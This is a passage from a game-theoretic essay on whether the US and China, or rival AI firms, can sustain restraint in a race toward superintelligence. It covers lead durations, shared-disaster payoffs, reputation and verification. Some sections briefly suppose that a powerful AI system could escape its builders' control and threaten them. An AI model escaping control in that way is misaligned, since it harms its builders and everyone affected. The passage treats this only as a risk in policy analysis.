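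On other measures, open models also stay fairly close behind the best commercial ones, but the trend depends on which measure is used. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests understate it. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But open models can stay close without overtaking. The newsletter Interconnects describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best commercial models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

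Followers can keep up in several ways. They can study models whose developers publish the weights, or train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic said Chinese rivals are rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, a claim it made while asking for tighter export controls. A state might also steal a model's weights. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop the most capable state attackers. A thief would still need enough chips and skill to run and improve the stolen model.

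None of this shows how leads would change once AI research had sped up a great deal. The lag figures cover released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer whose models were speeding up its own research would have a strong reason to keep the best ones to itself, and followers then could not distill them. Followers can also now rent the leader's models to help with their own research. Without that help, Epoch AI's average gap of eight points, at 9% a point, would make the leader's research about twice as productive as the follower's. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that it may be hard to detect or rule out an explosion in AI progress in advance.

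### From better models to power over a rival

A lead in AI does not by itself give a country power over others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would be leading in, by how much and for how long. AI-driven drones, for example, require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units as well as good software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. A country with very advanced AI might overpower one with today's AI, but not one that was only slightly behind.

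Economic dominance also requires people to use the technology, and adoption has been slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Like Hassabis, they think an acceleration is more likely in software and mathematics than in messier work. Still, they think small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power if progress became fast enough.

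Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The winner would have to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that command them, or intercept almost every missile. Much of this would take large amounts of new hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests that a system might shut down an opponent's forces by hacking, which would avoid the need for hardware, but an attacker would have to be nearly certain that it had missed nothing.

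Deterrence protects a country from conquest much better than it protects its economy. A state can keep all its missiles and still lose most of its export markets, and a company that falls behind has no military deterrent. The running example is therefore more realistic if deterrence shrinks the prize rather than eliminating it. A side that is likely enough to win will still be tempted by the smaller prize.

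### What it would take to stay ahead for good

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb based partly on stolen designs. American leaders did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. For a winner in AI to make its dominance last, it would have to stop every serious rival from copying, stealing or rediscovering its methods, perhaps by cutting off chips or threatening force, and keep doing so indefinitely. Rivals might also use sabotage to bring it back to their level. Superintelligent systems could make this policing much easier, which is the best reason to think an AI monopoly would outlast the nuclear one, but the winner's government would still have to be willing to carry it out.

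A lead can also change hands without changing who finishes first. In one of Gan's scenarios, both sides agree to a 36-month pause, but the follower secretly keeps going until it overtakes the leader. With nobody left to copy, the follower then has to rely on its own research, which runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Once the leader restarts, it still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's lead would matter only if the follower could use it before losing it.

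### How long a lead must last to break restraint

Suppose that the prize in the running example fades. At the last step, a lone defector has an even chance of getting 10 a round for n rounds, while its rival gets 0. Then the rival catches up, and both race for 1 a round. Defection without any prize is worth 14. Winning adds 9 a round for n rounds, which is worth 81 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) today. With an even chance of winning, defection is therefore worth

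14 + 40.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 54.5 − 40.5 × 0.9ⁿ.

Restraint is still worth 30, and the odds of disaster in a race are the same as before. The last column of the table again shows how sure a side must be that its rival will hold back.

| Rounds the lead lasts | Value of lone defection | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1 | none |
| 2 | 21.7 | 9% |
| 3 | 25.0 | 34% |
| 4 | 27.9 | 67% |
| 5 | 30.6 | restraint fails |
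| 10 | 40.4 | restraint fails |
| forever | 54.5 | restraint fails |

Restraint holds if the winner's lead would last four rounds but fails if it would last five. With six-month rounds, the threshold is between two and two and a half years. A lead therefore does not have to be permanent to undermine restraint, and one as long as the American nuclear monopoly would be more than enough. The less likely a side is to win, the longer the lead must last to make defection worthwhile, from three rounds when winning is certain to 11 when the chance is 30%.

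With a four-round lead, each side does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back brings 30 and racing brings 27.9. If the rival races, racing brings 11.7 and holding back brings 7.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both self-enforcing, whereas with a permanent lead only mutual racing is.

If a lead is temporary, patience again favors restraint, because patient rivals give more weight to the long period after the lead ends, when both sides get 1 a round instead of 3. If the lead is permanent, by contrast, very patient rivals have the most to gain by racing. At a discount factor of 0.99, a lead with an even chance of success would have to last 58 rounds, or 29 years, before defection was worthwhile. A government that plans for generations and expects its rivals to catch up eventually therefore has good reason to hold back.

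### Acting on a belief in a permanent prize

Each side has to choose before anyone can know how long a lead would last, so it acts on what it expects. Suppose a lead would last four rounds. A knows this, but B is convinced that the winner would stay ahead forever. B then values defection at 54.5 and races no matter what A does. A can see that B is wrong but still does better by racing too. Each gets 11.7 instead of the 30 it could have had.

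Suspicion can have the same effect. With a lead of four rounds, A will hold back only if it is at least 67% sure that B will too. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B believes the prize is permanent and will therefore race, A can be at most 60% sure, so it races. B may be just as well informed and have the same suspicion about A, in which case both race even though neither believes the prize is permanent.

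Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about real governments. They think racing tends to convince a rival that it must race too, which could make the race "a self-fulfilling prophecy". In their payoff table, doubts about dominance lower the reward for racing alone to the reward for mutual restraint, so a side no longer gains by racing if the other holds back. As with the four-round lead, though, each side still races if it expects the other to.

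Public statements feed these expectations. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over such projects. American readers may take this as a reason to keep a safety margin. But Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act, and cites a warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became durable.

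B can have reason to defect without being convinced that a lead would be permanent. Suppose it thinks a lead would probably last four rounds but might be permanent. Defection is then worth 27.9 plus 26.6 times the chance of permanence, which exceeds 30 once that chance is above 8%. If the likely alternative is a two-round lead, a 25% chance is enough. To hold back in the four-round case, B would have to be at least 92% sure that the loser could catch up. The lag between today's open and commercial models is not enough evidence for a government to be that sure about a period in which AI does most of the research.

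## When the last step endangers both sides

In the cases considered so far, the last step is dangerous only when both sides race for it. But an AI system powerful enough to defeat a rival for good might also escape its builders' control, which would harm the winner as well as the loser. If both sides expect this, each may prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. The unraveling argument depends on mutual racing being the only self-enforcing outcome at the end, and that would no longer be true.

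### A final stage that can reward or punish

In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that a folk theorem also holds for long games with a known end. The main condition is that a single round has more than one self-enforcing outcome, and that every player does better in one than in another. Players can then promise the better outcome in the last round as a reward for earlier cooperation, and threaten the worse one as punishment. The promise and the threat are both believable because neither side gains by departing alone from either outcome.

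An ordinary round of the dilemma does not meet this condition, but only the end of the game has to. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats any repeated game as a series of ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can survive if the end-game contains a large enough threat. Near the end, players refrain from racing because of that threat. In earlier rounds, they can also threaten to race in all the rounds that remain.

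What a defector can still lose therefore matters more than whether the game has a last round. Benoît and Krishna illustrate this with an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives them nothing. The discount factor starts near 1 and falls toward one half, where all future cooperation is worth only 2. If a lone defector gets 5, the gain of 3 eventually exceeds the value of future cooperation, and cooperation unravels back to the start even though there is no last round. If a lone defector gets 4, the gain of 2 never exceeds that value, and cooperation can last.

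Cooperation may hold even if only one side has something to lose at the end. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened the condition that the final outcomes must matter to every player. Suppose they matter only to A. The threat of the worse final outcome can then make A reward B in earlier rounds, by holding back while B races, or punish B, by racing as well. B gets 5 when rewarded and 1 when punished, so B has something to lose too.

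### The running example with a shared disaster

In the earlier version of the last step, a lone defector had an even chance of winning 10 a round forever and ran no risk of disaster. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that its system causes a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If the defector avoids disaster, it still has an even chance of winning. Overall, it has a 20% chance of the permanent prize and a 20% chance of a failed attempt, after which both sides race for 1 a round. Defection is worth

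5 + 9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 24.8.

Restraint is still worth 30, so A will hold back if it is sure that B will.

Suppose that if both sides race, the chance of disaster is again 60%, each side has a 10% chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance that neither wins but disaster is avoided. Racing is then worth 1 + 9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 11.8 to each side. A side that holds back while the other races gets nothing now and benefits later only if the other's attempt fails harmlessly, so holding back is worth 1.8.

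| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 30, 30 | 1.8, 24.8 |
| **A races** | 24.8, 1.8 | 11.8, 11.8 |

Each side now does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both self-enforcing. Benoit and Krishna's mechanism can therefore apply. Suppose that A and B are one round short of the last step and will hold back there only if neither has defected before. Holding back now is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 to A, while racing is worth 5 + 0.9 × 11.8 = 15.6. When a final race was certain, A gained 2 points by racing one round early. Here A loses more than 14 points by doing so, so cooperation does not unravel.

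The result depends heavily on the size of the danger. The table assumes the chance of disaster is the same whether one side races or both do. Its last column shows how sure a side must be that its rival will hold back.

| Chance of disaster | Value of lone defection | Value of mutual racing | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 | 28.0 | restraint fails |
| 40% | 34.7 | 17.2 | restraint fails |
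| 50% | 29.8 | 14.5 | 98% |
| 60% | 24.8 | 11.8 | 66% |
| 70% | 19.9 | 9.1 | 43% |
| 80% | 14.9 | 6.4 | 27% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 3.7 | 14% |

Restraint becomes possible only when the chance of disaster reaches about 50%. Even then, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, because holding back alone does not make disaster less likely. If a second racer did add to the danger, A would hold back against a racing B only if mutual racing were at least 97% likely to end in disaster.

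The chance of disaster has to be so high partly because, in the example, disaster and total defeat both leave a side with nothing. If a side thinks human extinction would be much worse than losing to its rival, a smaller chance is enough. At a 15% chance, disaster would have to count as a loss of about 114 points, nearly four times the whole value of restraint.

### Forgiving a defector

The threat to race at the last step has the same weakness as the threat behind a halt two steps short: both sides would do better if they forgave a defection, here getting 30 each instead of 11.8. If B expects A to forgive, defecting one round early again gives it 32, more than it would get from restraint.

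*Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies which equilibria survive if players can renegotiate in this way. As the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs narrow to either a single point or a connected range of efficient payoffs, where neither player can gain without the other losing. Cooperation can therefore survive renegotiation, but not if it depends on threats that both players would rather drop.

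In the example, forgiveness undermines restraint in the earlier rounds but not at the last step. A side that races alone at that step can expect only 24.8 because of the disaster, which renegotiation cannot undo. Forgiveness may also be harder than the calculations imply. To hold back at the last step, A must be 66% sure that B will too, and B has just given it a reason for doubt. A may race because it no longer trusts B, even if it never decides to punish B.

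### When firms can keep pace with safety

The example treats the last step as a single gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead makes the danger depend on how fast two firms advance. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total progress it has made. The safety level, the capability that current safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the safety level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk either stays constant or grows as that firm moves further above the level.

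A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's capability. Two firms that pace themselves advance together at speed g and face no risk, whereas two that race advance at speed 1 and their profits grow faster until a disaster ends them.

The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cut-offs. In the simplest case, the risk is the same at any distance above the safety level. If the risk varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

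| Disaster risk | What is self-enforcing |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Suppose the safety level rises half as fast as the firms can go, so g is 0.5. At full speed, a firm's profit grows by 20% a year from its own progress and shrinks by 15% a year from its rival's. Racing together instead of pacing adds half of the 5% difference, or 2.5% a year, to each firm's profit growth. If the disaster risk is below 2.5% a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and pacing cannot last. If a rival is already racing, a firm's own extra speed adds half of 20%, or 10% a year, to its profit growth. If the risk is above 10% a year, a leading firm would therefore gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 2.5% and 10%, each firm paces if it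 expects the other to pace and races otherwise.

Fiercer competition widens this middle range. If a firm lost 19% a year to its rival's progress instead of 15%, the lower cut-off, where pacing becomes possible, would fall to 0.5%, because the firms would gain almost nothing if both raced. Racing would still be self-enforcing up to a risk of 10%.

A small difference in payoff can be enough to keep a race going. In one example from the middle range, the rival will keep racing whatever the leader does. Slowing down until the rival catches up would then earn the leader only about 1.5% less than racing at once. If the rival would instead start pacing after catching up, the leader would do better to wait for it.

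In the middle range, the threat of permanent racing can enforce pacing because each firm would carry it out if it expected the other to race. Above the upper cut-off, the threat is no longer credible, but the firms don't need it to keep pacing.

But cooperation between the firms is not always safe. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions, two firms in the middle range can both earn more by taking turns advancing beyond the safety level than by pacing. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so this arrangement can benefit both firms while endangering everyone else.

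The limit on how long firms can hide new models without undermining pacing applies only in the middle range. Above the upper cut-off, pacing survives no matter how long firms hide them. Outside evaluators who track a firm's internal progress could shorten that time and so make pacing possible in more cases.

### Backward induction that leads to stopping

In Fudenberg and Koh's other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, backward induction favors restraint. Neither firm goes past a certain limit, because each can stop there for good, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Only advancing the technology is risky, so once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built and face no further danger.

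Fudenberg and Koh find this limit by asking when a firm would stop if its equally advanced rival had just stopped. Going a little further raises the firm's profit but adds risk of disaster. The limit is the first point where the added risk equals the percentage gain in profit.

The same method leads to racing in the ten-round dilemma because the final decision there is different. In round 10, each side's best choice is to race whatever the other does, and working backward from that makes racing the best choice in every earlier round. In *Racing to Ruin*, the final decision belongs to a firm whose rival has already stopped, and its best choice is to stop as well. The rival can therefore safely stop first.

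In the running example, a visible and irreversible stop would help in the same way when the chance of disaster is 60%. If A stops first, B gets 30 by stopping too and only 24.8 by racing, so A no longer needs to be 66% sure beforehand that B will stop. Without the danger, B would get 54.5 by racing, so it would race, and A's stop would be a terrible mistake. An irreversible stop by one side is therefore a good way to coordinate if both sides fear the technology, but not if either mainly wants to win.

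Even when backward induction stops the race, it may do so late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, two firms divide a growing prize, and the firm with the better technology gets a larger share. For the values they use, firms that could sign a binding agreement would both stop after advancing 1.0 units, with about a 22% chance that a disaster had already happened. Without such an agreement, if the division of the prize is moderately sensitive to a lead, the technology reaches between 1.9 and 3.5 units in every equilibrium, and the chance of disaster along the way is between 44% and 78%.

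The more strongly a lead affects the division, the further out the limit lies, and the limit grows without bound as the contest approaches winner-take-all. A contest for a permanent prize is close to that extreme. In the model, rivals can coordinate on stopping, but this result is least reassuring for races in which one side might win everything.

The argument also assumes that each firm is sure the other is rational, and that firms cannot restart once they stop. If they can restart, the limit disappears, and threats to resume could either keep a race going past where the limit would have been or support an earlier, safer stop.

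### Separate conditions for the leader and the follower

Two equal rivals have the same reasons to stop, but the United States and China may not be equal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose once between pausing and racing toward superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. In the harshest version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If C is 2, for example, a catastrophe is as bad as two safe wins are good.

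In this model, a state that pauses can still win. If both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which the states are fairly certain what it takes to succeed. It gives the lowest C at which each state would pause.

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Leader pauses if follower does | Follower pauses if leader does | Leader pauses even if follower races |
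|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | always | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The side that is behind is harder to restrain. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides pause, so it has little to gain from extra speed and would pause if the follower did, whatever the harm from a catastrophe (C). The follower has only a 12% chance, and taking risks is its best hope of overtaking. If C were 2, the leader would pause and the follower would race, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

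They also describe racing as the dominant outcome when the states are nearly equal. Under their formulas, however, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 1.6, a lower threshold than for any unequal pair. Equal states also depend most on trust, because neither would pause against a racing rival until C reached 8.9.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, equal states could sustain a pause at a C of about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence has almost the same effect, because extra speed then improves a state's chances less.

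These results complicate the advice to build a large lead before offering a deal. A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing, and both must agree to a deal.

### An argument that the race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and tries to turn them into an argument for restraint:

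1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A state that saw its rival about to get such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it was finished.
4. A system able to defeat every other military would also threaten its own builder if it escaped control. Progress fast enough to give such an advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control.
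5. Whoever commanded the system would gain the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end its democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which they would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if they expected others to. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a lone racer gets 2 and its victim 0. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only 11% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, compared with 66% in the running example. The two examples have the same structure, but how hard cooperation looks depends almost entirely on the payoffs chosen.

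The fourth premise is the strongest part of the argument because it links the danger to the size of the expected advantage. Someone who expects a sudden, overwhelming advantage cannot easily also assume that the system will be easy to control. This link shows that the danger would be greater than with slower progress, but it doesn't show that the chance of disaster would be anywhere near 50%.

The second premise affects the result more than it seems to. A state that cares only about survival gains nothing from dominating a rival that was never going to attack it. In the running example, the permanent prize would then be worth no more than the 3 a round from mutual restraint. Lone defection would be worth 5 + 9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 23 even with no chance of disaster, and restraint would already hold. The shared danger is therefore an extra reason to hold back for states that race only out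 of fear, but it has to outweigh the prize for states that also want to dominate.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how fear alone can still start a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States would then build, because that halves the chance of the worst outcome. It would hold back only if it became confident that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%. Katzke and Futerman therefore put most of their hope in verification, which could give each side that confidence without changing what either wants.

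### Disagreement about the danger

Shared danger restrains both sides only if both believe in it, because if the more optimistic side races, the other has to follow. Suppose the true chance of disaster in the running example is 60%, and A knows this, but B thinks it is 30%. B then values lone defection at about 39.7 and races, and A has to race too, just as when B wrongly believed in a permanent prize. Each side's actual expected payoff is only 11.8.

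Roussel and colleagues justify their figure of 15% with surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The responses show serious concern but also wide disagreement, and 10% is far below the risk needed to support restraint in the running example. For restraint to make sense at such odds, each side would have to regard a disaster as much worse than defeat.

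Roussel and colleagues argue that people see losing control of AI as increasingly harmful. They point to open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but their model depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing to each other. The evidence for that is weaker, because most of the polls cover only Americans and a government can sign a declaration without giving anything up.

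### Disasters that hurt one side less

The example also assumes that a disaster leaves both sides with nothing. If B expected to keep 1 per round after a disaster, the same as in an ordinary race, defecting alone would be worth 30.2 to B, and it would no longer hold back. A government with hardened bunkers, or one that blamed past accidents on foreign carelessness, might convince itself that it would keep that much.

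B may also have less to lose. A company that is losing customers might expect less than 3 a round from mutual restraint. If it expected less than about 2.5, it would race despite a 60% chance of disaster. A company also cannot lose more than everything it owns, however many people a disaster harms. Governments are accountable for more of the harm, so the same danger could restrain them more than it restrains the companies they regulate.

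A danger that continues after everyone stops may encourage racing. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping ends the risk, but Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous once it exists. Firms then stop only if further progress would increase the danger fast enough relative to the sum of the discount rate and the existing danger. Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year and another unit of progress would add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk and 8% to profits. If the existing risk is 10% a year, the extra danger reduces a firm's future value by 2/(10 + 10), or 10%, which is more than the 8% gain, so the firm stops. If the existing risk is 30%, the loss is only 2/(10 + 30), or 5%, and the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Developers that believed their existing systems were likely to end in disaster would have less reason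 to avoid building more dangerous ones.

### When safety research revives the temptation

If danger holds rivals back, making the technology safer can set them racing again. Suppose that safety research lowers the chance of disaster at the last step from 60% to 40%. The payoff from defecting alone then rises from 24.8 to 34.7, and restraint fails. Both sides race and get 17.2 each, much less than the 30 each got from restraint when the technology was more dangerous. Even with no chance of disaster, racing would give each side only 28.

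Safety research still benefits rivals that are already racing, at every level of danger. It makes restraint harder to sustain when the two sides treat restraint as a fixed halt, because they can then benefit from safer technology only by breaking the agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that pace themselves move forward as the safety level rises, and faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

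A similar arrangement could work in the running example. If the research that lowered the danger to 40% also let both sides safely use better systems under their agreement, mutual restraint might be worth 3.5 a round instead of 3. Its total value would then be 35, slightly more than the 34.7 from defecting.

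## Reputation and doubt about the rival

Backward induction requires each side to be certain that the other is selfish and rational, but real rivals never have this certainty. Restraint can last a long time if a developer suspects that its competitor would keep a bargain even when it could gain by cheating. Restraint can also break down if the developer fears that its competitor would never slow down for anyone.

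### A small chance of a sincere partner

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) kept the known last round but left one player slightly unsure about the other. In the running example, A sees a small chance p that B is a committed reciprocator, which holds back in the first round and then copies A's previous move. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.

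Take a game of two rounds without discounting. A will race in round 2, because nothing comes after it. A selfish B knows this and races in both rounds. If A holds back in round 1, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 against a reciprocator, which is still holding back when A races in round 2, and 0 + 1 = 1 against a selfish B. If A races in round 1, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 against a reciprocator and 1 + 1 = 2 against a selfish B. Holding back is at least as good when

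8p + (1 − p) ≥ 6p + 2(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/3.

A longer game lowers the trust A needs, as it does with grim trigger. Over n rounds, holding back until the last round, or until B races, beats racing throughout if p is at least 1/(2n − 1). This threshold is about 5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for 100.

In games of three or more rounds, A also has a cleverer plan, which is to race in round 1 to see what B does. If B races too, A knows that B is selfish. If B holds back, A can make peace with it in the next round, losing only 1 point in total. But a selfish B can spoil this test by also holding back, and in a long game it has good reason to.

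Kreps and colleagues prove this by comparing B's gains from revealing that it is selfish with its gains from hiding it. If B races when a reciprocator would have held back, A knows that B is selfish and both race from then on, so B ends up at most 4 points ahead of what it would get if both raced throughout. If B keeps copying A, its total stays close to A's, and A can secure a payoff that rises with p and with the number of rounds left. With the running payoffs, copying puts B at least 2p(n − 2) − 8 points ahead, where n is now the number of rounds left. With p at 10% and 100 rounds left, B is at least 11.6 points ahead, so it imitates the reciprocator.

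By this reasoning, B is certain to imitate while more than 6/p + 2 rounds remain, which is 62 rounds for a p of 10% and 602 for a p of 1%. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so imitation may last much closer to the end. The limit does not depend on the length of the game. In a 1,000-round game with a p of 10%, both sides hold back until at most 63 rounds remain, in every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on.

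Even a very indirect doubt can sustain cooperation. Suppose A knows that B is selfish, but B is not sure that A knows. B imitates a reciprocator to try to fool A, and A pretends to be fooled because it profits from the cooperation too.

Other kinds of doubt about a rival do less to sustain cooperation. Suppose everyone knows that A is selfish, while B might enjoy mutual restraint but is not committed to copying A. A will race in the last round, so B will race then too, even if it enjoys mutual restraint, and cooperation unravels as before. If each side might enjoy mutual restraint, cooperation can last until near the end, but both sides may also race throughout. A reputation for wanting a slower pace, which the chief executives' remarks at Davos might create, is therefore worth less than a reputation for always answering restraint with restraint.

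### Imitators in the laboratory

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by varying how likely participants were to face a reciprocator. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the experiment's four versions, in each of which participants made 200 choices. In one, they played 20 matches of ten rounds against other people. Two others used the same format but added a chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, 50% in one version and 0.1% in the other. In the last, participants changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

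Cooperation was highest when players had a 50% chance of facing a computer and lowest when partners changed every round. A 0.1% chance made no measurable difference compared with playing only people. By the end of the session, more than 60% of players cooperated in the first round of a match in all three versions with ten-round matches. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last, much as the theory predicts.

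Reputation did not explain all of the cooperation, however. People who changed partners every round kept cooperating at a fairly steady rate through all 200 rounds, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputations in the other versions were "well-deserved". Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007) write in *Altruism in Experiments* that the results make sense only if about 20% of participants really were altruistic. Selfish players therefore had a real group of cooperators to imitate.

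In a later experiment, in 2015, Cox and colleagues tried to remove the doubt altogether. They had 264 students play ten-round matches in which one player moved first in each round and the other responded. After five matches, the students unexpectedly played five more with new partners. In one of the experiment's two versions, the first movers could see everything their new partners had done in the earlier matches.

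Among first movers who had usually opened by defecting, 73% switched to usually opening with cooperation when they could see these records, compared with 32% when they could not. Overall cooperation was also higher when the records were visible, though the difference was only marginally significant. If cooperation depends on doubt, seeing the records should have reduced it instead. A second mover who had once betrayed a cooperative partner could no longer pass for a committed reciprocator, so the first mover should have defected from the start.

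Embrey and colleagues report Cox's explanation that players consider only how many rounds a partner is likely to cooperate for, not whether the partner is truly committed. A partner who usually defects in round 8 is still worth cooperating with until round 7. In the early stages of an AI agreement, rivals may therefore cooperate for years without believing in each other's sincerity. But the end is no safer, because each rival is still tempted to defect just before the other.

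### A good record when little is at stake

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) examined how well cooperation over small sums predicts cooperation over large ones. They had 110 students play 20 two-round games, each with a new partner. In each round, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The total stakes were the same in every game, but how they were split between the two rounds varied.

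When 90% of the stakes were in the second round, 78% of players cooperated in the first round and 8% in the second. The second round being the last does not fully explain this drop, because 38% cooperated in it when it held only 10% of the stakes. Across all the games with something at stake in both rounds, there were 232 pairs in which both players cooperated in the first round. In the second round, both cooperated again in only 26 of these pairs and both defected in 127, although a player could gain at most 60 cents by defecting.

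AI rivals have far more reason to hide their intentions until the last step. In the earlier example where the last step had a 60% chance of disaster, A would hold back only if it was at least 66% sure that B would too. A rival that put the chance of disaster at 30% would race. Suppose B secretly holds this view and the last step is ten rounds away. By racing now, B would gain 2 points but lose about 11 points from cooperation over the next nine rounds, as well as the chance to surprise A at the last step, which B values at about 7 points today. So B holds back for now, as a sincere partner would.

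A therefore can't learn from B's record whether B is sincere. If A began by thinking there was a 50% chance that B was sincere, A should think the same after ten rounds of perfect restraint, because an imitator would have behaved the same way. To become 66% sure, A would need to see B pass a test that about half of all imitators would fail. If A began at 20%, the share of altruists in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, about seven in eight imitators would have to fail the test for A to become 66% sure.

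### Acts that an imitator would refuse

An expensive gesture, such as a large donation to safety research, is not enough to distinguish a sincere B from an imitator. At the last step, winning A's trust is worth 18.2 points to a sincere B, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing. An imitator that puts the danger at 30% expects to gain 19.8 points by exploiting that trust, so it would pay slightly more for the gesture than a sincere B would.

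A useful test must put a side that plans to race at a greater disadvantage than a sincere one. Suppose B lets in inspectors who would notice a secret project early, so that a lone racer's chance of winning, if no disaster occurs, falls from a half to a quarter. A sincere B gives up nothing it planned to use. For the imitator, the value of racing alone falls from 39.7 to 25.5, below the 30 it gets from restraint. It must either refuse the inspectors, which reveals its plans, or accept them and lose its reason to race. If it accepts, A no longer needs to know whether B is sincere.

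Experiments in which people choose their own commitments give some support to this kind of screening. Embrey and colleagues describe one by Schneider and Weber, in which players could choose how long to stay with a partner. Conditional cooperators were more likely to choose long matches, and cooperation was higher when players chose the length than when the experimenters set it. But a patient imitator would choose a long match too. In another experiment, by Hauk and Nagel, players could decline to play and take a sure payment, an option rival AI developers don't have. Those who chose to play cooperated much more, but overall cooperation was no higher when the people who declined were counted.

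Even a sincere leader may no longer be in charge at the last step. At Davos, Amodei was confident that he and Hassabis could reach an understanding, but either could leave his job. Suppose A is 80% sure that B's present leader is sincere, sees a 50% chance that someone else will be in charge at the last step, and would be 50% sure of that person's sincerity. A is then only 65% confident that B's leader at the last step will be sincere, which is just too low for restraint. Internal rules can raise that confidence if they bind successors, for example by requiring an independent board to approve any step beyond an agreed limit. They help only if a new leader cannot quickly change the rules or replace the board.

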